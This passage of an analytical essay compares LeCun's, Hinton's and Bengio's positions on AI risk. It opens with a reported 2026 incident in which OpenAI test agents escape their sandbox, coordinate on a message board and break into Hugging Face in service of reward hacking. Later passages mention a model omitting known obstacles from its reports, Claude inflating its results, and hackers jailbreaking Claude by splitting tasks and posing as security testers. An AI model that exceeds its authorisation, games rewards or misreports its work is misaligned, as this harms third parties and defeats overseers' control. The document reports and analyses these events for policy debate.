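OpenAI later measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during this test, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. It also has monitors that read an agent's chain of thought. OpenAI estimates that these monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This strongly supports LeCun, because the company already had the tools that would probably have prevented the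 attack.

The "horribly designed" claim is harder to judge. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown weaknesses. Nearly all complicated software has such weaknesses. A sandbox that holds a weak agent may not hold one that is better at finding them, so companies have to keep improving their sandboxes just to stay equally safe.

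In 2023, Kahn reported, LeCun said that people "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they hadn't tested thoroughly "inside of sandboxes and virtual environments". He was counting on the tests to contain any failure, just as an engine that explodes on a test stand rarely hurts anyone outside the building. In 2026, however, an accident was caused by the tests themselves.

### Whether the agents did what OpenAI asked

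OpenAI asked each agent to break into a particular program, not to attack another company, and some of the agents recognised this. One noted in its chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope". Another reasoned that its task was to exploit the target program, "not external HF". It paused, but when a different agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation and carried on.

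Wijk and colleagues found that the agents generally realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help with the cheating and because they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

The reasoning published in August contradicts Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models might not even have considered their work cheating. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may be right about the lack of malice.

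Not all of the agents went along with the intrusion. One called it "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Others took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. LeCun expects good AI to police rogue AI, and these agents are a small example of that, but they were heavily outnumbered.

In one sense, LeCun's remark is true. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding success, and it found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Training then reinforced the cheating. The agents were doing what training had rewarded, even though it went beyond their instructions.

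But if that is what LeCun means, he has accepted much of Russell's argument about the coffee robot. An ordinary goal, such as passing a test, led the agents to seek access and passwords that nobody wanted them to have. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* quotes LeCun as writing that machines would have to be "specifically designed" to take over or destroy humanity, and that "we will obviously design them to not do so". But nobody designed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had designed the agents' environment to prevent it, though an attack on one company is very far from a takeover.

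OpenAI doesn't share LeCun's reading. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company wrote that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed" and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Bengio said in September that humanity was "losing control" of AI and that autonomous agents were the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). His claim goes further than the July evidence supports, because OpenAI regained control of the agents once it knew what they were doing.

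### Whether a preventable accident is reassuring

Most plane crashes are preventable, at least in hindsight. That is good news only if somebody does the preventing. LeCun's third step predicts that engineers will see flaws while they are small and correct them in time. OpenAI's timeline allows a fairly direct test:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known unauthorised message for other agents |
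| 26 May | An agent gets onto the internet without permission |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | After repairs, agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own programs on Hugging Face's servers |
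| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

The flaw appeared while it was still small, as LeCun would expect. The first message was a request for a missing file. But the people who saw the early signs and the people who handled the July outage didn't have the same information, so OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing without understanding what had gone wrong. About six and a half weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the break-in. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in that time, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

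The off switch also worked once OpenAI had a reason to use it. The agents had been running since 8 July, and the delay was in discovering that OpenAI was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned this when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and heard that they had already been cancelled.

The underlying flaw, which researchers call reward hacking, is much older. A system collects its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. OpenAI's example is a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which an AI learned to circle endlessly, collecting the same targets, instead of finishing the course. That flaw was minor and easy to see. OpenAI says it has since invested heavily in finding and patching reward hacking, yet as its models have become more capable, their reward hacking has become more complex.

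I think this is the most serious evidence against the comparison with aircraft. LeCun is right that problems tend to appear early, in weak systems that can't do much damage. But this one first appeared in a cartoon boat, and after engineers had ten years to correct it, it appeared again in an attack on a real company.

A single incident doesn't prove that developers will never correct the problem. OpenAI now trains its models to stop and report when a task is impossible, and it rewards them for how they complete a task as well as for completing it. Jet engineers also needed decades to make aircraft safe, but AI is becoming more powerful while developers study its failures, unlike the Comet during the investigation of its crashes.

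### Whether companies stop

OpenAI did pause training more than once. After the attack, it paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security and alignment. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says this caused significant costs and delays.

In late September OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". The company also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

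LeCun's best evidence for "just don't build it" is that OpenAI gave up time and a product while it was in a close race with Anthropic and raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This shows that competition does not make every pause impossible.

It is weaker evidence that companies stop soon enough, because OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had broken into another company. The earlier time, in July, OpenAI restarted its tests within days of the outage, much as the airline returned its Comets to service before anyone had found the cause.

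The pauses were also short. Nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Users could also talk it into answering forbidden requests more easily, a problem OpenAI partly corrected before release. Developers can fine-tune language models to refuse dangerous requests, as LeCun said in Seoul, but they may have to repeat the work for a new version.

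In Seoul, LeCun opposed slowing AI development, yet his fourth step relies on companies being willing to stop. He could fairly reply that grounding one faulty aircraft is different from slowing aviation. But an airline doesn't have the final say on whether its aircraft are safe, and the manufacturer doesn't run the inquiry after a crash.

AI has only the beginnings of such a system. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI for giving them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and called the exercise an excellent precedent, but a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* asked for "NTSB-level access", referring to the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The Dong-A Ilbo cites a Reuters report that outside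 researchers investigating an OpenAI hacking incident didn't receive all the relevant records until their final visit. The newspaper also says that the companies involved in such incidents didn't report them to the authorities.

Amodei has suggested giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies, with desks, badges and company laptops. OpenAI has since agreed to some form of this, according to Zvi in *AI #197*. This would be like having inspectors in an aircraft factory, though inspectors can only object to the problems they find if they have no power to ground the aircraft.

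LeCun's condition in Seoul, that AI needs proper safety standards, therefore matters a great deal. But in 2023 he favoured separate rules for each use of AI. Those rules would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during research and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

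## LeCun's exchanges with Hinton and Bengio

LeCun has defended his views against Hinton and Bengio on stage in Toronto, on social media, and in replies to remarks they made elsewhere. All three expect machines to surpass human intelligence, and LeCun and Bengio both call today's language models unsafe. But the three men disagree about whether engineers will make these smarter machines safe in time, and about what a safe machine would look like.

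### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun debated Bengio at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, supported it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI and cognitive science researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed it.

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four debaters beforehand, and The Hub published the transcripts. LeCun said his main point would be the turbojet argument, which he had made in Paris earlier that month. He told Griffiths that safe AI is "just another engineering problem". On stage he offered objective-driven AI as the solution, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording.

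Bengio's main point to Griffiths was that once AI smarter than us is easy to get, it is "almost certain" that somebody will give it instructions that could lead to a catastrophe, out of malice or misunderstanding. He also gave a version of Russell's coffee argument, and added that a machine may need to control its surroundings, including us, to survive. He didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, and he didn't know when dangerous systems would arrive. But he said he would worry even if they were 20 years away, because the world had spent decades doing little about climate change.

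LeCun answered the first point by arguing that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. He pointed out that social networks already rely on AI to take down terrorist propaganda. During the debate he allowed that attackers sometimes have the advantage, but he saw no reason to think this would always be true of AI. Content moderation is a real success, but its mistakes are easy to repair because somebody can remove a missed post the next day. That is not possible with an engineered virus after its release, however good the defenders' AI is.

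Tegmark argued that companies that replace their workers, and eventually their chief executives, with AI will outcompete companies that don't, and that the same goes for armies and governments. People could end up controlling nothing, in an economy that doesn't need them. LeCun replied that AI would stay docile and make people stronger, but Tegmark's scenario could happen without any criminals or disobedient machines, because competition pushes the machines' owners to hand over more decisions. Mitchell's better answer was that AI might not perform well enough to force anyone to hand over decisions, and that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their ability to decide things.

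Mitchell mainly argued that a "dumb superintelligence" makes no sense, because a machine smarter than people in every respect would not misread a request to fix the climate as a request to exterminate humanity. This counters the crudest versions of the paper-clip story, but a machine could understand what people wanted and still pursue something else, as a fraudster does. Her criticism of exaggerated evidence was stronger. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out of websites) and lied to him. She investigated and found that a person had suggested using a hired worker and had typed everything in.

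LeCun told Griffiths that people do abandon dangerous technology, and gave the example of Project Orion, an American plan from the 1950s for a nuclear-powered spacecraft. He said that such projects ended because they were too dangerous. But a treaty was also a major reason Orion ended. The spacecraft was supposed to fly by setting off nuclear bombs behind itself, and in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The example supports Bengio's wish for international rules at least as well as it supports LeCun's confidence in engineers.

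When Griffiths asked which of his opponents' arguments he took most seriously, LeCun named the question of how to design AI for safety. He said he had thought of a potential solution, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." Moments later he concluded, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." He also bet that autoregressive language models would disappear within five years, by June 2028.

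### Where the two sides talked past each other

LeCun argued that there was no existential threat because engineers would deal with the danger. Bengio replied that anyone who proposes a solution has already admitted there is a problem. It was unclear from the motion whether "threat" meant the danger before or after safety work, so both men could be right. Safety work may remove the danger, but the people doing it need to believe that the danger would exist without it.

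The debaters also spent a lot of time on dates and on the limits of language models, although the motion mentioned neither. LeCun and Bengio were fairly close on dates. Bengio counted LeCun among the experts who thought AI smarter than people could come within a few years, and LeCun argued that some other technology, not language models, would produce it. Mitchell and LeCun opposed the motion for incompatible reasons, since she saw no prospect of superhuman AI in the foreseeable future and he expected it to arrive and be safe.

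Other arguments were about policy. LeCun wanted AI to be open-source and compared it to Wikipedia, which millions of people check. Someone can accept that a threat exists and still favour open models or oppose a pause. Mitchell said that talk of extinction distracts from disinformation and bias. Such talk is a distraction only if the threat is negligible, which was the question being debated.

The clearest disagreement was over probability. LeCun put the risk at about that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark estimated at 1 in 100 million. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, gives Tegmark's own figure for AI as more than 10%. This is at least ten million times higher, though neither man seems to have specified a period. Von Wendt's article originally listed a risk of 10–50% for Bengio, but a comment evidently by Bengio corrected this.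 The range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, not extinction, and came from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers.

### The vote

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Ninety-two percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email.

Sources disagree on the result. The video shows 61% for the motion and 39% against. The organisers later published a tally of 64% to 36%, which a commenter copied under von Wendt's article. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the official page, gives the swing as −3% and names LeCun's side as the winner, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a gain of 4% for his side. The 3% and 4% figures probably come from the same votes, rounded before subtraction in one case and after it in the other.

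The official shift is therefore three points, which means very little. The number of people who answered the email is unknown. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the audience, the second vote would have a margin of error of about four points, which is larger than the shift. People who reply to such an email are also unlikely to be a random sample.

LeCun and Mitchell won the debate under its rules, which give the win to the side that gains votes. But almost two thirds of the people who voted afterwards still thought AI posed an existential threat, so the win is not evidence that LeCun persuaded most of the audience.

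Von Wendt, who admits to being heavily biased towards the side opposing LeCun, suspected that Mitchell helped LeCun look moderate by being more dismissive than he was. LeCun had accepted that superhuman AI was possible and could be dangerous, and said only that nobody would be stupid enough to build an unsafe one.

### The posts of autumn 2023

In an October 2023 Facebook post, LeCun asked AI experts who didn't believe in extinction threats to speak up. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is* reported that Bengio argued with him in the comments. By then Bengio's warnings had become more dramatic, and he had called on the world's powers to form a group to defend humanity.

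At the end of the month, the quarrel on X turned to motives. LeCun accused the heads of the leading AI companies of using fear to obtain rules that would protect them from competition. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had made a similar charge, and Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. LeCun then told Hinton that he and Bengio were inadvertently helping companies that wanted open research and open models banned to protect their businesses.

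By adding "inadvertently", LeCun changed his accusation to one about the effect of the warnings, not Hinton's intent. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he wasn't trying to help Google, but his warnings could still help the company, whether or not the danger is real.

Hinton and Bengio had also just co-written a paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which asked large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, a commitment few companies would have proposed themselves.

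Hinton also argued on X that LeCun could think the risk of an AI takeover was minuscule only by giving a lot of weight to his own opinion and hardly any to the opinions of equally qualified experts. Giving those experts even a little weight would raise his estimate greatly. Suppose LeCun is 99% sure that his own estimate of 1 in 100 million is right, and allows a 1% chance that the right estimate is 10%, the bottom of Hinton's range. His overall estimate should then be about 1 in 1,000, or 100,000 times higher.

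LeCun can reply that counting experts is a poor way to settle an engineering question, and that many experts agree with him, which is presumably why he wanted them to speak up. But their support doesn't help much with this problem, because to get back to anything like the asteroid figure, he would have to be almost certain that Hinton and Bengio are wrong.

### Bengio's 2024 essay

In July 2024 Bengio published a long essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, answering sceptics one position at a time. Several of those positions are close to LeCun's.

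Some sceptics think human-level AI is decades away. Bengio replied, much as he had in Toronto, that nobody knows when it will arrive and that safety methods, laws and treaties take years to develop. LeCun usually responds that progress will be gradual enough for people to develop them along the way. So they disagree here about how much warning there will be, and the date matters less than either side's interviews suggest.

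Bengio thought the pursuit of profit could conflict with public safety. On the Toronto stage he had given the example of fossil-fuel companies, which hid the harm they were doing, and had concluded that governments need to step in. LeCun came close to agreeing in his 2019 answer to Russell about the same companies, since both LeCun and Bengio expect the law to protect the public when companies won't. Other sceptics expect companies to build only well-behaved AI.

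LeCun and Bengio disagree much more about open models. Bengio had long supported open-source software, but he argued that developers can't recall a powerful model after releasing it, and that users can strip out its safety training. LeCun's comparison with Wikipedia doesn't address this, because an editor can reverse a bad change to Wikipedia in seconds, but nobody can recall a copy of a model that someone has downloaded and altered.

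The essay also addresses the complaint that fear of AI resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. Bengio answered that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. If LeCun's asteroid figure were right, the complaint would be fair and the risk wouldn't justify reorganising an industry. But if the probability were 10%, or even 1%, it would be foolish not to reorganise the industry around it.

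### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

In August 2025 Hinton told CNN that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". He thought the industry's plan of keeping machines submissive would fail, because machines much smarter than people would find ways around any restriction. The only case he could think of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it was a mother and her baby. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts into AI.

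LeCun replied that Hinton was basically proposing a simplified version of what LeCun had been saying for years. In LeCun's design, guardrails such as empathy and submission to humans serve as instincts.

LeCun and Hinton agree that training a machine to talk nicely isn't enough, and that concern for people has to be part of what drives it. But LeCun's reply doesn't address Hinton's main point, which was why he thinks machines won't stay submissive.

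Care and submission can also require opposite actions. If a toddler reaches for a kitchen knife, a submissive machine would hand it over, while a caring one would put it out of reach. A mother responds to her baby's crying, but she decides when it goes to bed and what it eats. If Hinton's machines treated people like that, we might live very well without being in charge. Some definitions of existential catastrophe, such as the permanent loss of human control, would cover this outcome, though Hinton regards it as the good one.

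LeCun's version leaves people in charge, but it depends on the machine being unable to get round its guardrails, whereas Hinton's depends on the machine not wanting to. A mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop loving it, because she can foresee what would happen to the child. A machine that cared about people would likewise have a reason to protect that concern from change. The same instrumental reasoning makes Russell's robot dangerous, but here it works in people's favour.

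Hinton's proposal would help people only if engineers gave the machine the right concern the first time. A machine that cared about something slightly different from human welfare would protect that instead, and would resist anyone who tried to correct it. LeCun wants people to keep revising guardrails as they discover mistakes, which Hinton's proposal would make harder. They disagree about how such machines would behave, but nobody can build one yet, and neither man has shown how to give a machine empathy.

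### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Bengio wants AI that understands the world without having goals in it. He compares today's AI to a baby tiger, which may grow up friendly or dangerous, and says that current systems have "goals that we did not put in" (World Economic Forum, 2026). In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he writes that deceptive and self-preserving behaviour becomes more common as systems get better at reasoning and planning. He attributes this behaviour to pre-training on human writing, which passes on human drives, and to further training that rewards a system for pleasing people.

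LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio launched in June 2025, is trying to build his alternative, Scientist AI. Its core is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no preference about what happens. *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026), an attendee's notes on Bengio's talk in Montreal that February, describes the main parts.

The predictor considers many theories of how the world works and weights each by how well it fits the evidence and how plausible it was beforehand. Statisticians call these weights a Bayesian posterior. To estimate the chance that an action causes harm, it averages over the theories:

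P(harm | action, data) = sum over all theories *i* of P(harm | action, theory *i*) × P(theory *i* | data)

In the example of the robot carrying a knife past somebody in a kitchen, again with invented numbers, one theory is that the person has seen the robot. This theory has a weight of 90%, and under it the chance of a cut is 0.1%. The other theory, with a weight of 10%, is that the person hasn't noticed the robot, and under it the chance is 30%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3.1%. A system that used only the more heavily weighted theory would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 30.

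Bengio would also change what the predictor learns from text. A language model that reads "the earth is flat" learns that people write this. Bengio would turn the sentence into "Author A wrote that the earth is flat", which is true, and make the predictor give a separate probability to the claim itself. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains that verified facts would have a different syntax from things people merely said. People could then ask what the system believes rather than what a person would probably say.

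The training must not reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions. If a system published forecasts of bank failures and training rewarded it whenever one came true, it could learn to predict failures that its own forecasts would cause. Bengio therefore wants the training to depend only on existing data, with no feedback from the consequences of a prediction. This excludes reinforcement learning, the method behind today's agents. Some forecasts will still affect what they describe, and several different ones might each come true if published. The predictor must then choose among them without regard to their consequences.

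Bengio measures how far a predictor behaves like an agent by comparing two probabilities:

G = P(goal achieved | people use the predictor) − P(goal achieved | no prediction)

If *G* is above some threshold, the predictor counts as an agent pursuing that goal. Bengio argues that this can't happen by luck, because achieving a real goal takes many coordinated steps. For example, a Go player with a 1 in 100 chance of finding each right move would have a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of finding a hundred in a row.

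That is convincing about luck, but hidden goals in current systems come from training, so nearly everything depends on whether the training restrictions work. When someone at the workshop asked whether the predictor might develop goal-seeking shortcuts anyway, Bengio said that preventing this was a big part of the work. The measure also has a problem, because even a useful predictor will score above zero on some goals. An accurate storm warning, for example, raises the chance that people survive. It isn't obvious that a single numerical threshold can separate good advice from manipulation.

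If this works, Bengio promises that people can trust the predictor when it is highly confident. It might withhold information, but it wouldn't lie. However, the promise is strongest for an ideal posterior, which a neural network can only approximate.

### The dispute after Delhi

LeCun and Bengio both spoke at the Montreal workshop on 5 February 2026, then sat on the same panel and took the same side in its main argument. Alessandro Lazaric, another panellist, asked why a trained policy, which goes straight from a situation to an action, should cope with new situations any worse than a world model does. LeCun answered that a world model is much simpler to represent than a rule for the right action in every situation. Bengio agreed and added that a system with a model can work out what to do in situations its training never covered.

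Later that month both men attended the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. LeCun criticised "overblown expectations" about AGI there, according to Capacity's *Yann LeCun slams AGI hype, says human-level AI is years away* (2026). In a post reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, LeCun said Bengio had told the summit that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. "I completely disagree with the whole premise," LeCun wrote. He didn't think "any system can do anything useful without an objective", and he recommended objective-driven AI, "the exact opposite" of Bengio's approach.

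Part of this is a misunderstanding about the word "objective". Training always has an objective, such as minimizing prediction error, and this includes the training of Bengio's predictor. But that doesn't mean the finished system has goals. A weather model, for example, is useful without having a goal for the weather. LeCun's own world model is a predictor of this kind, and only the cost module ranks outcomes as better or worse. LeCun's design therefore already separates prediction from goals, as Bengio wants to do.

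Bengio's position is also less absolute than LeCun made it sound. He told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" people could build AI without "hidden goals, hidden agendas". In Montreal he said that developers could build agents on top of the predictor, provided people controlled what the agents were for. He acknowledged in an interview with Rob Wiblin that he had focused heavily on non-agentic predictors in his presentations and could have communicated the idea better.

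The two designs, side by side, look like this:

| | Objective-driven AI (LeCun) | Scientist AI (Bengio) |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of knowledge | Video and other sensor data | Text, with claims kept apart from verified facts |
| What it predicts | The next state, as a list of numbers that nobody has labelled | The probability that a statement is true |
| Where goals come from | A cost module that people design, plus a trained critic | Nowhere in the predictor; people may add goals when they build an agent on it |
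| What stops a harmful action | A fixed guardrail on predicted states | A confident estimate that the action is dangerous |
| Main unsolved problem | Writing guardrails for things like obedience and empathy | Making sure training creates no hidden goals |

LeCun's design is weakest where it needs a rule like "don't hurt people", which nobody can write as a formula over unlabelled numbers. Bengio's has an advantage there because somebody could ask his predictor in ordinary language whether an action would hurt people. LeCun's design is better suited to speed and the physical world. A robot in a kitchen can't wait for a probability in words each time a person moves, and LeCun's colleagues at least have working robot arms.

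Some problems affect both designs. A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once someone has it play the highest-rated move. Similarly, connecting Bengio's predictor to a planner creates an agent, and the planner will search for actions that the predictor wrongly rates as harmless. Planners exploited the world models' errors in this way in Tian and colleagues' experiments. Bengio's averaging over many theories should make such mistakes rarer, but a search through enough plans might still find one.

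LeCun and Bengio also explain the danger of current language models differently. LeCun blames imitation without objectives. Bengio agrees about the imitation, but thinks training by reward adds goals nobody chose. The attack on Hugging Face five months later fits Bengio's explanation better, since training had reinforced the agents' cheating and they persisted for days, which is hard to describe as a lack of objectives.

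LeCun could reply that OpenAI's agents had the wrong kind of objective, one that training had left inside a network where no engineer could read or limit it. That would be a reasonable defence of his design, but it would also concede Bengio's point about hidden goals.

### What the three men agree and disagree on

LeCun and Bengio have each expressed great confidence in a design that nobody has finished building. LeCun told Griffiths he had a solution and so wasn't worried. Bengio, who felt "desperate" three years before his *Fortune* interview, is now much more hopeful, but he still wants companies to stop developing more capable systems in the meantime. LeCun has become more scornful of restrictions. According to French Tech Journal, he said at the VivaTech conference in Paris that anyone who would block language models as too dangerous was being "a medieval obscurantist". He compared the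 security fears to the spam and scams that came with email, which he said people had fixed.

| Question | LeCun | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will machines surpass human intelligence? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When? | Still years away, and not through language models | Perhaps within 20 years, as LeCun described his view in 2023 | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years, as of 2023 |
| Would an ordinary goal give a machine a reason to preserve itself? | Yes, but only a weak one that designers can override | Yes | Yes |
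| How large is the risk of extinction? | About that of an asteroid | 10–20% | He gives no figure here, but says it isn't tiny |
| What would make advanced AI safe? | Fixed objectives and guardrails | An instinct to care for people | A predictor with no hidden goals |
| Should the machine submit to people? | Yes | He doubts that submission can last | People should control any agent built on the predictor |
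| Does anybody know how to build it? | Parts of it work; the guardrails don't exist yet | No | LawZero is trying |
| Should developers release powerful models openly? | Yes | No | No |
| Should AI development slow down? | No | He wants governments to act urgently | Yes |

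## The charge that extinction warnings serve large companies

LeCun told Hinton and Bengio that their warnings helped large companies inadvertently. He accuses the people who run those companies of doing it on purpose, and the accusation usually combines four claims:

1. The warnings are false.
2. Company leaders make them for their own gain.
3. The rules they ask for would outlaw open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.
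4. The warnings do harm of their own, particularly to young people.

Each claim could be true without the others. A company could exploit a real danger to hold back its competitors, or sincerely believe in an imaginary danger and support a bad law because of it. The first claim depends on LeCun's arguments about motives, planning and guardrails, and no fact about lobbying can prove it. The other three are about companies, laws and readers, so people can check them more directly.

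### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when established companies, with or without bribery, shape regulations to protect themselves from competitors. Suppose every AI developer needs a licence, and the lawyers, tests and paperwork cost $5 million a year. A company with sales of $20 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with sales of $10 million would spend half its revenue on them. The big company might therefore lobby for the licence despite having to pay for one too.

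LeCun made this charge to the *Financial Times* in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he said. He blamed the "superiority complex" of companies that thought only they could develop AI safely.

Tegmark had posted that nobody could refute the case for extinction risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". At the end of the month LeCun replied by naming Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the ones doing the lobbying, according to DailyAI. Two days later he wrote that at least one large technology company, meaning his employer Meta, was releasing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that his company was not seeking regulatory capture.

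LeCun had some grounds for suspicion. In May 2023 Altman had asked US senators to create an agency to license powerful models. He said he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things," as Fortune (2023) reported. The same article quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, on the reasons for the company's secrecy. He thought it would become obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise, but admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

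LeCun's side had commercial interests too. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023), an Associated Press report, described technology leaders on both sides lobbying for rules that would favour them. Meta wanted other companies to build on its Llama models, and The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* compared this to Google's strategy with Android, in which the basic software is free and the money comes from services. Since both sides were lobbying, it is more useful to look at what each company did when a legislature wrote a rule.

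### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

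LeCun campaigned against it. He argued that lawmakers should regulate applications instead of the underlying technology, and that developers would stop releasing models if the law held them responsible for how strangers used those models.

The bill exempted small developers by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Someone who modified another company's model became responsible for it only after spending $10 million on the modification. The bill did not ban open weights. It required developers to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they controlled.

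LeCun's point about liability was stronger. If someone had spent $50,000 stripping the safeguards from an open model and then used it to attack a power grid, a court could have asked whether the original developer had taken reasonable care. A company with a closed model would have faced the same question, but it could have watched for misuse and cut people off. The same duty would have been harder for Meta to meet than for OpenAI. However, the duty would first have applied to a future Meta model, because the largest Llama model of July 2024 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than 40% of the threshold.

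OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Large companies were thus opposing a law that exempted their small competitors, as self-interest would predict, so LeCun was right to be cynical about them. But in the most important fight over AI regulation up to then, he was on the same side as OpenAI and Google, two of the three companies he had accused.

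Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. LeCun had objected in 2023 to "arbitrary limits on computation levels". DeepSeek-V3, a strong open-weight model released in December 2024, lent some support to both objections because it took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold.

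A year later California adopted a milder law, SB 53, with Anthropic's endorsement. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that exceed the same computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they can still release weights. Anthropic's support for this law is hard to explain as an attempt to burden start-ups.

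### Anthropic's espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The company estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work. When Senator Chris Murphy responded by demanding urgent regulation, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture", and wrote that they were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

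There were reasons to be wary of the report. Security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces others needed to confirm the attack. Anthropic said that Claude had often exaggerated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

But the incident was a poor argument against open models, because the hackers had used a closed one. They got past its safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks and telling Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. A company that wanted to advertise closed models would be unlikely to choose this story, although it does show one advantage of them. Anthropic noticed the hackers and closed their accounts, which nobody could have done if the hackers had been running a downloaded model on their own computers. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any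 human hackers, which made the basic claim about AI's abilities much harder to dismiss.

### The open letter of July 2026

LeCun's claim about open models faced a clearer test in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign.

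| Company | SB 1047, 2024 | Letter defending open weights, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then cautiously favoured it | Did not sign |

LeCun charged that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were campaigning in 2023 to make open models illegal. By 2026, two of their three companies had publicly signed on to the opposite position. Signing required little of them, and Axios pointed out that both still depend on the closed-model business, but LeCun's charge against "the companies" by then applied mostly to the third.

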